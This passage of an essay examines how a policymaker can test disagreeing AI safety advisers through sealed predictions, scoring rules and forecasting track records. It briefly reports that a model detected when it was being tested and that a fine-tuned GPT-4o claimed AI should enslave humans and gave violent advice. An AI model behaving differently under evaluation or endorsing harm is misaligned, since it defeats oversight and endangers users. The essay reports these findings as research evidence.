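Quick results can still mislead. In 2009 neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis of the time found brain activity that seemed to track the emotions in the pictures. This happened because the analysis did not correct for the number of comparisons it made. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) describes the same problem in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside AI models.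 Several popular methods give plausible explanations even for networks that have random settings and have learned nothing. A researcher who judged these methods by how sensible the explanations looked would get encouraging feedback every time.

Neel Nanda's interpretability team at Google DeepMind ran into a milder version of this. It spent most of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks trained to break a model's internal activity into recognisable parts. At first the team measured how well the autoencoders reconstructed that activity, and Nanda admits in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that he learned little in the first half of the year. The team then tried using autoencoders for tasks with a clear measure of success. The autoencoders were good at suggesting unexpected explanations for a model's behaviour, but simpler methods were better at detecting or changing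 a concept the researchers already had in mind. The team now aims to check exploratory work against an objective task after about two weeks.

A minister can give considerable weight to a researcher's hunch about an experiment if the researcher has run many similar experiments against controls, such as a random network, that could have exposed a mistake.

### Judging research programmes

Choosing a research programme is a bet on a whole approach, and the result may take years to arrive. The researcher with 400 experiments might have worked on only four programmes. Someone who chose between promising and hopeless programmes by tossing a coin would get all four right one time in sixteen. Among 32 such researchers, about two would have a perfect record, and they might well mistake their luck for skill.

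Even after years, the feedback can be hard to interpret. On 3 December 2026, Lindsey (2026) explained in *Interpretability team priorities update* why Anthropic's interpretability team had changed its priorities. The team had mainly pursued a long-term plan to understand neural networks fully by breaking their mechanisms into parts that people can interpret. Over the previous year it had moved towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had described a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

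A complete account of a model's mechanisms had proved difficult to produce, which counts against the original plan. But Lindsey also gives reasons why a team might change course even if its original plan was working. Newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so people who monitor that reasoning may miss more. Models had also misbehaved in real incidents, and investigators needed to know why.

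Other researchers had meanwhile become more hopeful about understanding networks. Much of the field had come to believe that a network packs unrelated concepts into the same neurons, so researchers must untangle it before they can study it. Part of the evidence was a pattern that Nick Cammarata and Chris Olah found in an image model in 2019, in which the representation of a car seemed to spread into neurons for dogs. In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that they had misread the pattern. Cammarata has never seen another example of its kind and knows of nobody who has published one. Cammarata writes that, with better tools, researchers can now understand most neurons, even in language models with trillions of parameters.

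Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis, and later evidence may overturn it too. Shone and Dunlap (2026) offer some support in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*. They also find neurons easier to interpret than earlier work had assumed, although neurons usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained for the purpose. If Cammarata is right, two of the field's pioneers made a mistake in 2019 that one of them recognised about seven years later, after others had built research programmes on it.

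Within about two months, one experienced researcher announced that the outlook for understanding networks was far better than feared, and an experienced team explained why it had moved away from trying to understand them fully. The two positions are compatible, since a goal can be attainable and still take too long. But a minister could not have used either party's experience to decide which programme to fund. Experienced researchers are worth asking about how a project might go wrong, because they may recognise familiar problems. They have had too little feedback on which programmes succeed for their predictions to deserve much trust without stated reasons and interim results.

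### Judging whether a method prevents catastrophe

The advisers' exclusive claims are about catastrophe, which nobody has had practice judging. No researcher has watched dozens of superhuman AI systems and seen which safety methods held. If a method fails badly enough, nobody may be left to learn from it. If no catastrophe follows, the method may have worked, or the system may never have been dangerous. Kahneman and Klein give the example of firefighters in a skyscraper whose heat shielding was unexpectedly damaged. Their long experience with other fires had not taught them how such a building would behave.

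B can object that researchers can learn about catastrophes from smaller failures. Engineers learn from near misses, and safety researchers can study weaker systems with similar faults. Nanda recommends this approach, using tasks on today's models as stand-ins for problems that nobody can test yet. One of Nanda's examples is Claude Sonnet 4.5, which showed no misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's tests but could tell when it was being tested. Researchers compared its internal activity on prompts about testing with its activity on prompts about real users, and subtracted the difference. The model then seemed to stop treating the tests as tests, so they could try to measure its behaviour again.

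B can take this as evidence that developers find and fix such problems. C can reply that a perfect score had meant nothing, and that a more capable model might defeat the fix as well. Both readings are reasonable, and which one is right depends on how far lessons from weak systems apply to strong ones. No adviser has had feedback on that either.

Kahneman and Klein's conditions therefore give the minister no reason to trust anyone's intuition about whether a method will prevent catastrophe, including C's dread and B's optimism. Either untrained hunch could still be correct, and both C and B also have arguments and evidence that other people can examine.

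### From tacit judgment to deference

An adviser might respond that the minister is in no position to decide whose intuition to trust. Few experts would put the argument baldly, but it is implicit when they say that only people with years in the field can see why the other methods fail:

1. My judgment that only this method is safe comes from skill that I cannot fully put into words.
2. If I cannot put the grounds for a judgment into words, you cannot check it.
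3. If you cannot check the judgment of someone more skilled than you, you must defer to it.
4. You must therefore defer to my judgment that only this method is safe.

The first premise is partly true of any working researcher, but it assumes that the judgment comes from skill. Kahneman and Klein found that correct intuitions feel no different from mistaken ones, so the adviser may not know whether it does. They also hold that valid cues can in principle be specified, even when the person using them does not know what they are. An interviewer might recover some of these cues by taking the adviser through particular cases, as the researchers did with the nurses.

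Outsiders can check an expert's judgments against results even when the expert can't explain them. Suppose a nurse picks out 20 of 200 infants as likely to be infected, and 15 of the 20 later test positive, compared with 3 of the other 180. A hospital manager who knows no medicine can see that the nurse has noticed something, even without knowing what it was.

As for the third, A, B and C could all make the same argument. A minister who accepted it would have to believe all three of their claims, and at most one can be true. Greater skill may be a good reason to defer when experts agree, or when only one of them has it, but the minister's advisers have similar experience and contradict each other.

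The adviser can reasonably reply that the nurse's blood test comes back in a day or so, whereas the decisive result about a safety method may arrive only when it is too late to choose another. The minister would therefore be gambling by waiting for results. This is true, and it also means that nobody can check the central claim against its outcome in time.

But the delay also undermines the adviser's claim to have trained intuition. Experts train their intuition on the same sort of results that an outsider would use to check it. If there are no results yet for the minister to check, the adviser has had none to learn from either. If the adviser learned from smaller cases, the minister can ask how those turned out.

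The records may be missing, since a researcher can learn a great deal from hundreds of abandoned ideas without writing any of them down. The minister can then ask for predictions about new experiments. Good results would show skill at judging experiments, but the adviser would still have to argue openly that this skill carries over to judging catastrophic risks. An adviser who relies on theory instead of practice can state the theory. An unexplained warning can still be worth investigating if it comes from a safety researcher who has often been right about related questions, just as a hospital should take a good nurse's hunch seriously. Acting on the researcher's warning may be far more disruptive, though, because it could mean halting an industry rather than ordering a blood test.

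### Buying expertise one cannot recognise

Governments usually make up for what they don't know by hiring people who know more. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, argued in the essay *What Money Cannot Buy* (2020) that this often fails because money cannot buy expertise that the buyer cannot recognise. He made a similar case later that year in *When Money Is Abundant, Knowledge Is The Real Wealth*. Somebody may know how to turn a billion dollars into a cure for cancer, for example, but Jeff Bezos cannot tell that person from the thousands who wrongly claim to know, many of them sincerely. Wentworth concludes that "we must understand things ourselves".

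Wentworth gives the example of Louis XV of France, who died of smallpox in 1774. By Wentworth's account, a dairy farmer protected his family that same year by infecting them with cowpox. Despite his wealth, the king could not have distinguished the farmer's knowledge from the claims of countless healers.

The history of smallpox also contains a good counterexample, in which ethically dreadful trials let a non-expert choose between competing medical claims by looking at results. Inoculation, which used material from smallpox itself and was older and riskier than vaccination, had reached Britain by 1721. Caroline, Princess of Wales, supported a trial on six condemned prisoners, who agreed in return for their freedom. All six survived, and after further trials on orphans she had two of her daughters inoculated.

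One reader of Wentworth's essay replied that the ability to identify experts is itself a form of expertise. Collins and Evans call a similar idea meta-expertise, and a government can acquire it without mastering the whole field. It could hire researchers who had done well on problems with quick, checkable results, then have them assess candidates who are harder to judge. It could also borrow people who have spent years judging specialists in other fields, such as aircraft safety inspectors. *Expertise revisited II* distinguishes between the technical knowledge and the skill in judging that such people bring from another field. An inspector may know nothing about neural networks and still be good at noticing when an engineer has not tested something.

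Wentworth's argument is hardest to answer where no test is possible, but his remedy does not help much there either. A minister who studied AI safety for ten years would follow the advisers' arguments far better and might find a mistake in one, but would still have had no more practice than the advisers at seeing which methods prevent a catastrophe.

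## Testing researchers by having them predict experiments

Researchers who can't explain a hunch can still use it to predict the result of an experiment. Suppose C distrusts a monitoring tool that B relies on, but can't say why. The minister can ask C for the probability that the tool will miss at least one in ten deceptive answers in a trial next month, seal the reply, and open it after the trial. One prediction is weak evidence of anyone's judgment, but a hundred would show whether C's hunches about such tools are worth acting on.

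C has to answer before the trial because results tend to look obvious afterwards. Keeping a record of every prediction prevents C from later mentioning only the ones that came true. Several groups have tried versions of this test since 2025, mostly on AI models, and some included human specialists for comparison.

### Picking the better of two ideas

Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, took pairs of ideas from published AI papers and asked 25 specialists in language-processing research which idea in each pair had worked better. A pair might be two ways of jailbreaking a model, compared on at least three standard tests. There were five specialists for each of five topics, including alignment, and about two-thirds had published on their assigned topic. Each specialist judged 6 to 12 pairs, spending about nine minutes on each.

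The specialists' majority vote was right on 22 of the 45 pairs, or 48.9%, about what random guessing would give. The researchers also trained a version of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on the outcomes of 6,000 earlier pairs and let it search older papers. It got 29 right, or 64.4%.

With only 45 pairs, a panel that gets 22 right could have a true accuracy anywhere from about 35% to 63%, and chance alone could produce a seven-pair gap between the panel and the model. The evidence for the model's skill is stronger. The 45 pairs were a hard sample from a full set of 1,585, on which the model scored 77%. It also scored 63.6% on a small set of unpublished projects that it could not have read about. So these results can be predicted to some extent, and specialists may be able to predict them too.

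Wen and colleagues also picked out the specialist who scored highest of the five on each topic, and these five people together scored 60% on the same questions. Choosing them this way makes anyone who was lucky look skilled, so a minister can't conclude from the 60% that each topic has one person with real insight whom the others outvote.

Coin-tossing shows how large this effect is. Suppose five people each toss a coin to answer nine questions, the average number of pairs per topic. Let F(k) be the probability that one of them gets k or fewer right, so the probability that all five do is F(k)⁵. For example, F(6) is 0.91, so the chance that nobody gets more than six right is 0.91⁵, or about 0.62, and the chance that somebody gets at least seven is about 0.38. On average, the highest of the five scores is 6.2 out of 9, or 69%, which is better than the best specialists did.

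The specialists may have done worse partly because they thought alike, which makes it harder for one person to stand out. Each specialist agreed with the majority 75.1% of the time. Five people answering by coin toss would each agree with the majority 68.75% of the time, because each person's vote counts towards it. A minister can test whether a top scorer is skilled or just lucky by picking the top scorer on half of the questions and checking that person's score on the other half.

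Mathematical complexity was one thing that misled the specialists. When the more complex idea in a pair was the weaker one, they often chose it anyway. A non-expert listening to advisers could easily make the same mistake.

The experiment also bears on tacit judgment, because GPT-4.1, like the nurses, learned to predict well from feedback without learning to explain itself. Before training, it scored about 50%, and other leading models of the time did no better. Training on outcomes alone raised its score to 77%, while training it to write out its reasoning before answering left it at 48%. The researchers suspect that the reasoning was poor, since the model had produced it before it had any skill.

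### Directing experiments

Choosing between two finished ideas is only a small part of research. Jaffe and Sherburn tested whether people and AI models could direct a whole series of experiments. Their test, TasteVal, has eight tasks, in areas such as choosing training data and making models resist hostile prompts. The person or model being tested describes each experiment in words, reads the results and decides what to try next. A separate AI model does all the programming, so that programming skill is not mistaken for good judgment. Every participant gets the same coding model, which is not told whether it is working for a human.

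The 24 experts recruited had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford University. At least two experts attempted each task, without AI help in designing experiments, and the best attempt became the standard for that task. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours of computing on a single H100, a processor widely used for AI.

Their main measure is the compute multiplier, which compares how much computing two researchers need to reach the same score. If an expert takes 40 hours to reach a score and a model takes 20, the model's multiplier is 2. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37. Its final scores were only about 1.14 times as good as the experts' best, so its advantage was mostly that it reached good scores sooner.

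A minister would care more about how much the human experts differed from one another. Jaffe and Sherburn mention a "large variance in human performance" but give no figure for it. A minister could have learned little from a figure anyway, because each expert made one attempt at one task, and a single good attempt may be luck. The AI models made six attempts at each task, and a model's multipliers on different tasks often differed by a factor of ten or more. If people's results vary as much between tasks, the researcher who does best on one problem may judge the next one poorly.

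The records of the attempts contain some signs of good judgment that an outsider could look for. The strongest human experts first measured how much the score varied when they repeated the same experiment, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that variation. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment. An aide who knows no machine learning can ask an adviser how much a result would change if someone ran the experiment again.

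Experts also had trouble putting their plans into words. An automatic monitor rejected an average of between five and six experiment descriptions per expert, three-quarters of them for leaving out something the coder needed to know. Rejections fell by 69% between the first ten hours of computing and the last ten. Describing an experiment is easier than explaining why it is worth running, but the improvement is some reason to press an adviser who says a judgment can't be put into words.

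TasteVal's tasks have quick results and a clear score, which safety research often lacks. To test how much this matters, Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method from two AI models on four of the tasks. The models' multipliers fell by roughly half, although with so few tasks the drop could be due to chance. No human experts attempted this harder version.

### Confidence in one's own experiments

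An adviser who has designed an experiment may claim to know better than anyone else how it will turn out. *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) tested this claim on AI models. Six models read seven recent papers and proposed 415 small follow-up experiments. For each one, the proposing model set a success threshold and gave a probability that the result would pass it. Other AI models then ran the experiments, including those the proposer had ranked last.

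Kanke graded the forecasts with the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the result passed, 0 if it did not). Lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. The proposers scored 0.192, while predicting the average success rate from the other papers for every experiment scored 0.240, so the proposers had some skill.

But a fresh copy of the same model, which saw only the paper and the written proposals, predicted the results about as well. The difference was 0.006, with a 95% interval that included zero. The proposers had also read the paper's code and searched the literature, but neither measurably helped. Kanke notes that the design may partly explain the small difference, because each proposal had to be complete enough for another model to carry out, so the proposer knew little that wasn't written down. Human researchers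 may know more about their own experiments than they write down. A minister could test this by giving the adviser's written plan to one of the adviser's colleagues and comparing their forecasts.

Kanke's results also show that whether an experiment passes can depend on the threshold its proposer sets. On one paper, four proposers tested the same idea, that a model's own errors do more harm than random errors of the same size. Three set the threshold at a difference of 5 percentage points and passed. The fourth set it at 8 points and failed, although the AI reviewers judged that all four results supported the idea. An adviser who says that most of their experiments succeed may just be setting low thresholds.

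### A result that safety researchers did not expect

The best-known case of failed prediction in safety research is emergent misalignment. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming tasks in which every answer contained a security flaw. They expected the model to write insecure code, but it also told users that AI should enslave humans and gave violent advice to people with ordinary problems. On a set of questions unrelated to programming, it gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, compared with 0% before training. The rate for the newer GPT-4.1 was about 50%.

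Before publishing this result, the team surveyed experts. Owain Evans, who supervised the work, told the 80,000 Hours podcast in 2026 that they asked people to predict the result without revealing that they already had it. He called it "a little survey" and said the respondents did not expect the result. *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* describes it as a pre-registered survey of experts, meaning that the team recorded its plan before collecting the answers. Betley and colleagues write in Nature that the findings surprised researchers in the field, but they give no figures from the survey.

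The survey suggests that safety researchers had a poor understanding of how training in one area affects behaviour in others, which is a good reason to doubt anyone who is certain about it. The survey cannot help a minister choose between experts if they all missed the result. It probably also makes the field look worse at prediction than it is, because the team ran it after finding something surprising, and nobody surveys experts about the many experiments that turn out as expected. A fair test would use experiments chosen before anyone knew the results.

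Later work also shows that whether a prediction is right can depend on which model it is about. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites an attempt to repeat the finding on 12 models whose weights anyone can download. Only two became misaligned consistently. An expert who said "this won't happen" would have been wrong about GPT-4o but right about most of those 12.

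Some tests of judgment in safety research do not use results. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, asked experienced researchers which of two safety proposals was better. They used 92 pairs, discussed disagreements before settling the scores, and kept only judgments that the researchers felt strongly about. They estimate that human researchers agree with these judgments 77% of the time, while Fable 5 agreed 60% of the time. This test measures whether someone shares the taste of established researchers, who may all be wrong. The specialists that Wen and colleagues tested agreed with their majority about as often as the human researchers agreed with the *TASTE* judgments, yet that majority did no better than chance.

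### How far the skill carries over

Two studies of AI forecasters give some idea of how far skill at predicting one kind of experiment extends to another.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, asked a model to predict which changes to a training recipe or a running system would help most. They compared its ranking with the true one, using a correlation where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. When the model could read records of earlier experiments in the same setting, the average correlation rose from 0.51 to 0.77. In a separate comparison, where the records came only from other settings, it rose from 0.63 to 0.73, though all the settings in that comparison involved training small language models from scratch.

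Experience can also mislead. In one case, a simple statistical method predicted that a new version of a training procedure would improve a model, because similar changes had improved other models. The change made the model worse. Unlike the others, it already used a form of the procedure.

In *Alignment Forecasting* (2026), Chen, Lee and colleagues tested predictions closer to the advisers' dispute. They wrote more than 5,000 questions about whether training a given model on given data would make a fault, such as deception or telling users what they want to hear, more common. Their forecasting system learned from the results for 12 weaker models and made predictions for five stronger ones, on data it had not seen. Given one case in which the fault appeared and one in which it did not, the system rated the first as more likely to show the fault about 80% of the time. Leading AI models without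 this training did so between 48% and 65% of the time.

This supports B's view that developers can learn about stronger systems from weaker ones. The support is limited because the stronger models were still ordinary chatbots and Chen and colleagues measured faults with multiple-choice questions. When they used the forecasts to remove harmful training data, the models did better on those questions, but the benefit in open-ended conversations was unclear.

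### A test for the three advisers

The minister could run a test of this kind on A, B and C as follows:

1. Each adviser proposes the same number of new experiments, says exactly what result would count as a "yes", and declares any unpublished results that bear on them.
2. A referee whom all three accept removes vague questions and duplicates, and fixes the thresholds.
3. Each adviser gives a probability for every experiment, including those the rivals proposed. The referee seals the answers.
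4. Outside experimenters, who have not seen the predictions, run every experiment several times.
5. The referee publishes all the questions, predictions and results.

The questions should address the dispute as directly as current systems allow. Researcher A might predict that a model trained only to answer questions will show no sign of pursuing goals when given a standard set of tests. B might predict that a monitoring team will find nine out of ten faults deliberately planted in a model. C might predict that a model that passes every test after safety training will fail a new set of tests written by outsiders.

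When each side proposes questions, no side can limit the test to topics it knows well. The referee should still report each adviser's score on the rivals' questions separately, since doing well on those is more impressive. Another reason to have a referee is that an adviser could propose trick questions to embarrass the others.

The advisers' scores need a baseline. In Chen and colleagues' test cases, the fault appeared about 22% of the time, so someone who always answered "no" would have been right about 78% of the time without knowing anything. The referee can balance the questions so that "yes" and "no" are right about equally often, or compare each adviser with a simple rule such as "always no". It would also help if a few researchers from outside the three camps answered the same questions. If they do as well as the advisers, the advisers' special experience is not adding much.

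Repeating the experiments shows how much of each result is noise. Jaffe and Sherburn ran 24 experiments nine times each and estimated the error that even a perfect forecaster would make. That error was about a third of the error from assuming that the last score would repeat. Without the repeats, a minister might blame an adviser for errors that nobody could have avoided.

C might decline to take part, arguing that no experiment on present systems tells us much about superintelligence. This position is consistent, and refusing is not evidence that C is wrong, but C could not then cite good experimental judgment as a reason for deference. The test also could not distinguish B from C if they made the same predictions about every experiment that anyone can run today.

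### How many questions the test needs

The test has to be long enough to tell skill from luck. Suppose the questions have yes-or-no answers, a guesser is right half the time, and an adviser is right with probability p. The minister wants no more than a 5% chance of passing a guesser and an 80% chance of passing the adviser. The number of questions needed is roughly

n = [(1.645 × 0.5 + 0.842 × √(p(1 − p))) / (p − 0.5)]²

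where 1.645 and 0.842 are the values of the normal distribution that correspond to 5% and 80%. For an adviser who is right 60% of the time, n is about 153. A guesser would get 76.5 of these right on average, with a standard deviation of about 6, and would reach 87 about one time in twenty. The adviser would average 92 and reach 87 about four times in five.

Comparing two advisers takes more questions than testing one, because luck affects both scores. The table gives the approximate number needed for each. Its last column assumes that the two advisers' errors are unrelated.

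| Adviser's true accuracy | Questions to tell the adviser from chance | Questions each to tell the adviser from a rival who is right 50% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 620 | 1,230 |
| 60% | 150 | 300 |
| 70% | 37 | 73 |
| 80% | 15 | 30 |

Detecting an edge over chance that is half as large takes roughly four times as many questions. With the 45 pairs that Wen and colleagues used, a minister would have a good chance of detecting the edge of an adviser who predicts correctly 70% of the time, but would usually miss that of an adviser who is right 60% of the time.

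If both advisers answer the same questions, only the questions they disagree on help show who predicts better, so fewer questions may be needed. Suppose they give the same answer to 70% of the questions, and one is right on 60% of all the questions and the other on 50%. About 180 shared questions would then be enough, instead of 300.

Other complications increase the number of questions needed. If three guessers each have a 5% chance of passing, there is a 14% chance that at least one of them will, so the minister needs a higher pass mark for three advisers than for one. An adviser who gets one question about an experiment right also tends to get the others about it right. If each experiment supplies ten questions and the correlation between an adviser's results on them is 0.3, then 300 questions provide only as much information as about 80 independent ones. The question bank that Chen and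 colleagues built has this problem, since its 5,000 questions draw on only 32 sets of training data.

Each adviser would need about 46 hours to answer 300 questions at the pace of Wen and colleagues' specialists. Kanke's experiments cost about $3 to $5 each, including the AI models' work, so running 300 would cost roughly $900 to $1,400 before any repeats. But each was limited to 45 minutes on one processor and used only small models. Experiments on frontier models are the most relevant to the minister's decision, and they cost far more. The minister could start by asking about a few hundred cheap experiments to find out whether any adviser predicts better than chance, then pay for a few dozen larger ones, which would reveal only big differences between the advisers.

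## Track records of forecasts about AI

New experiments take months to set up, but the minister's advisers have been making predictions about AI for years, and some of these have already come true or failed. A non-expert can check those outcomes, just as anyone in Santa Fe will be able to check Goldman's eclipse. Goldman adds that a correct answer is more impressive when the expert had many possible answers to choose from. A doctor who picks an effective drug out of tens of thousands has probably not guessed. He also thinks one expert's good record can support trust in others, because an expert who has proved reliable can train students and vouch for colleagues.

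Goldman admits that novices rarely have the track records they need. A juror, for example, can't look up a witness's past predictions during a trial. A minister's staff can search for past forecasts about AI, and they will find thousands with dates, nearly all about what AI systems will be able to do and when. But the minister's advisers disagree about which method would make the systems safe, so it matters what a forecaster was right about as well as how often.

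### Scoring a forecast

If an event happens, a forecaster who gave it a 51% chance and one who gave it 99% were both "right", despite their very different forecasts. A scoring rule takes the stated probability into account. It is proper if forecasters expect their best score when they state the probability they really believe. Two proper rules are in common use, and both are defined here so that a lower score is better.

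Under the Brier score, which Kanke used to grade AI models, lower scores are better. A forecaster who says 80% scores (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04 if the event happens and 0.8² = 0.64 if it doesn't. If 80% is the forecaster's real belief, the expected score is 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16. Claiming 100% to sound certain raises the expected score to 0.20, and so does hedging down to 60%. If the score were the plain gap between the probability and the outcome, without squaring, the forecaster could improve the expected score from 0.32 to 0.20 by exaggerating from 80% to 100%.

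The logarithmic score is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened, so lower is better. A forecaster who says 80% scores 0.22 if the event happens and 1.61 if it doesn't. The penalty is much larger for confident mistakes. A forecaster who says 99% and is wrong scores 4.61, and one who says 100% and is wrong gets an infinite score, which later successes can't offset.

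The choice of scoring rule matters a lot for unlikely events, the kind that worry safety researchers. Suppose one forecaster gives an event 2%, another gives it 8%, and it happens. Their Brier scores are 0.96 and 0.85, which look almost equally bad. Their logarithmic scores are 3.91 and 2.53, and the difference, 1.39, is the natural logarithm of 4. The second forecaster thought the event four times as likely as the first did, so the minister should shift towards the second forecaster's view by a likelihood ratio of 4 to 1.

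### What spoils a record

Many predictions are too vague to score. In 1951 US intelligence analysts wrote that an attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who had overseen the estimate, later asked his colleagues what odds they had in mind, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. If an adviser says "we expect our safeguards to hold up well", nobody can score the prediction without a date, a named test and a probability.

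People tend to remember correct forecasts and forget wrong ones. If 1,000 commentators each make one bold forecast with a 1% chance of coming true, about ten will be right, and those ten will be the ones interviewed. A single adviser can create the same effect by making many forecasts and quoting only the correct ones. To collect a full set of forecasts, a policymaker's staff can choose which publications and years to search before they look at any outcomes.

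Even a full track record may contain less information than the number of forecasts in it suggests, because forecasts about AI tend to be right or wrong together, like answers to several questions about one experiment.

The psychologist Philip Tetlock studied how experts respond when their forecasts turn out to be wrong. He became interested in the 1980s because highly respected analysts disagreed so deeply about how the cold war was going (Harford, 2026, *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*). Tetlock collected forecasts from 284 specialists over about two decades and reported the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). On average, the specialists did worse than simple formulas that projected recent trends. Those whose predictions had failed rarely concluded that their theories were wrong. Some said the event had nearly happened or would still happen. Others blamed a shock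 nobody could have foreseen, or said they had made the right mistake, because overestimating the danger was better than underestimating it.

Any of these defences can be true. Tetlock complained that experts used them mostly when they had been wrong, and seldom asked whether their correct forecasts had nearly been wrong too. Each of the minister's three advisers has such a defence available. If no catastrophe comes, C can say that it is merely late, or that C's own warnings prevented it. If a stepwise deployment goes badly, B can say that the company skipped a step. If a system designed to have no goals fails, A can say that its builders gave it goals by accident. The minister can ask each adviser now which excuses they would accept from a rival, and later hold them to that answer.

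### A tournament on catastrophic risk

Between June and October 2022, 169 people took part in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Some were experts on AI, nuclear weapons, biology or climate. The others were superforecasters, generalists selected for their high accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments. They answered 172 questions, some about the next few years and some about the rest of the century, and could earn money both for accuracy and for persuading one another.

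Experts and superforecasters disagreed most about AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that, across all causes, the median expert gave a 20% chance of a catastrophe by 2100 and a 6% chance of human extinction, while the median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%. Few participants changed their minds after months of argument. People who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for pandemics and nuclear war, so an adviser's fear of AI may partly reflect general pessimism.

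Some of the difference may come from who took part. Readers of the announcement pointed out that 42% of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which takes these risks very seriously, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. Estimates of very small probabilities may also be unreliable. In a separate survey, members of the public estimated the probability of extinction to be about a million times lower when they answered in odds instead of percentages. An employee of the institute thought the effect would be weaker among the tournament's participants, but nobody had tested them.

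By mid-2025, the outcomes of 38 questions were known. The organisers hoped to learn whether people who forecast the near future well tended to share a view of the distant future. If the most accurate forecasters had also been the most or least worried, policymakers would have had a reason to listen to that side.

*What did forecasters get right and wrong*, from the Forecasting Research Institute, found that the correlations between accuracy on its 38 questions and estimates of the various long-term risks were all close to zero. Superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own field were about equally accurate. The gap between the best and worst of the participating groups was 0.18 standard deviations, small enough to be due to chance. The superforecasters and experts did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the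 median participant.

Individual forecasters did not beat a formula that extended the current trend, or even one that assumed nothing would change. The formulas had an advantage because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but the median still did not beat the trend formula.

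The missing correlation rules out a strong relationship between short-run accuracy and views on catastrophe, but leaves room for a modest one in either direction. Suppose better forecasters did tend to worry less, with a true correlation of 0.2, and luck accounted for 70% of the variation in accuracy over 38 questions. The correlation in the data would shrink to about 0.2 × √0.3, or 0.11. Among 169 people, chance alone often produces correlations of up to 0.15, so the researchers would probably have missed the link. More questions resolve in 2030.

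Participants who were best at guessing what the others would say gave lower estimates of every risk. This is not yet a reason for policymakers to trust the lower estimates, because the skill shows only that these participants understood the group's opinions, and the whole group may be wrong. The institute is testing whether the skill is also an early sign of reliable long-range judgment.

The 38 questions covered bioweapons, nuclear weapons, energy technology and AI's progress on benchmarks, which are standard tests of ability. A participant could have answered all of them perfectly with no opinion on whether any safety method works.

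### Four results or one surprise

The experts did clearly better on four of the AI questions. Three were about the benchmarks MATH (competition problems), MMLU (a multiple-choice exam in many subjects) and QuALITY (comprehension of long texts). The fourth was whether an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils, as two did in July 2025. The table gives the probability each group assigned to the actual outcome.

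| Question | Experts | Superforecasters | Ratio | Product so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| MMLU | 25% | 7.2% | 3.5 | 8.0 |
| QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 | 17 |
| Olympiad gold | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 | 65 |

If the four results were independent, the minister could multiply the ratios and conclude that the evidence favours the experts by about 65 to 1. Someone who began with no preference would then be more than 98% sure that the experts understood AI progress better.

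Multiplying the four ratios to get 65 would greatly overcount the evidence, because the same companies improved the same kind of model, and faster progress than expected explains all four results. As an invented example, suppose both groups believed that fast progress would bring all four results and slow progress none of them, and that the experts gave fast progress a 25% chance and the superforecasters 10%. Each result on its own would favour the experts by 2.5 to 1, and so would all four together, because after the first result both groups would be certain of the other three. Multiplying the ratios would give 39 to 1. The real questions were less tightly linked, so the right figure is somewhere between the ratio for one question and 65, and probably much nearer the lower end.

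Choosing these four questions also favours the group that expected more from AI, and over the whole set the two groups tied. On green technology, forecasts of slower progress were more accurate. Hydrogen from renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters' median was 0.32 million and the experts' was 0.60 million. Different experts may have answered the green technology questions, but in both fields the experts expected faster change than the superforecasters did, and they were more accurate only on AI.

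A minister who cares about AI should give more weight to forecasters' records on AI questions than to their records on the price of hydrogen. It would be reasonable to favour the AI experts by perhaps 3 to 1 on how fast AI will improve, although even they thought AI was very unlikely to win an Olympiad gold.

### The expert panel

The tournament collected forecasts over a few months of 2022, before ChatGPT's release. Since mid-2025 the same institute has run a monthly survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) explain that they picked the panel's 339 experts as the sort of people policymakers would consult: heavily cited computer scientists, economists, technical staff at AI companies and policy researchers. These groups made similar forecasts, so a policymaker's choice of which one to consult would have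 made little difference.

Most of the panel again expected too little progress. The median expert thought that AI would solve 75% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2030. The best system had reached 94% by September 2026, according to Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Late in 2025, the median expert also forecast that AI would score 14% on a difficult programming test in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* acknowledges that a model from OpenAI scored 33% soon after the survey closed. One reader pointed out that the test had only 15 problems and that earlier models had together solved three of them, so the new model's five were a smaller advance than the percentages suggest.

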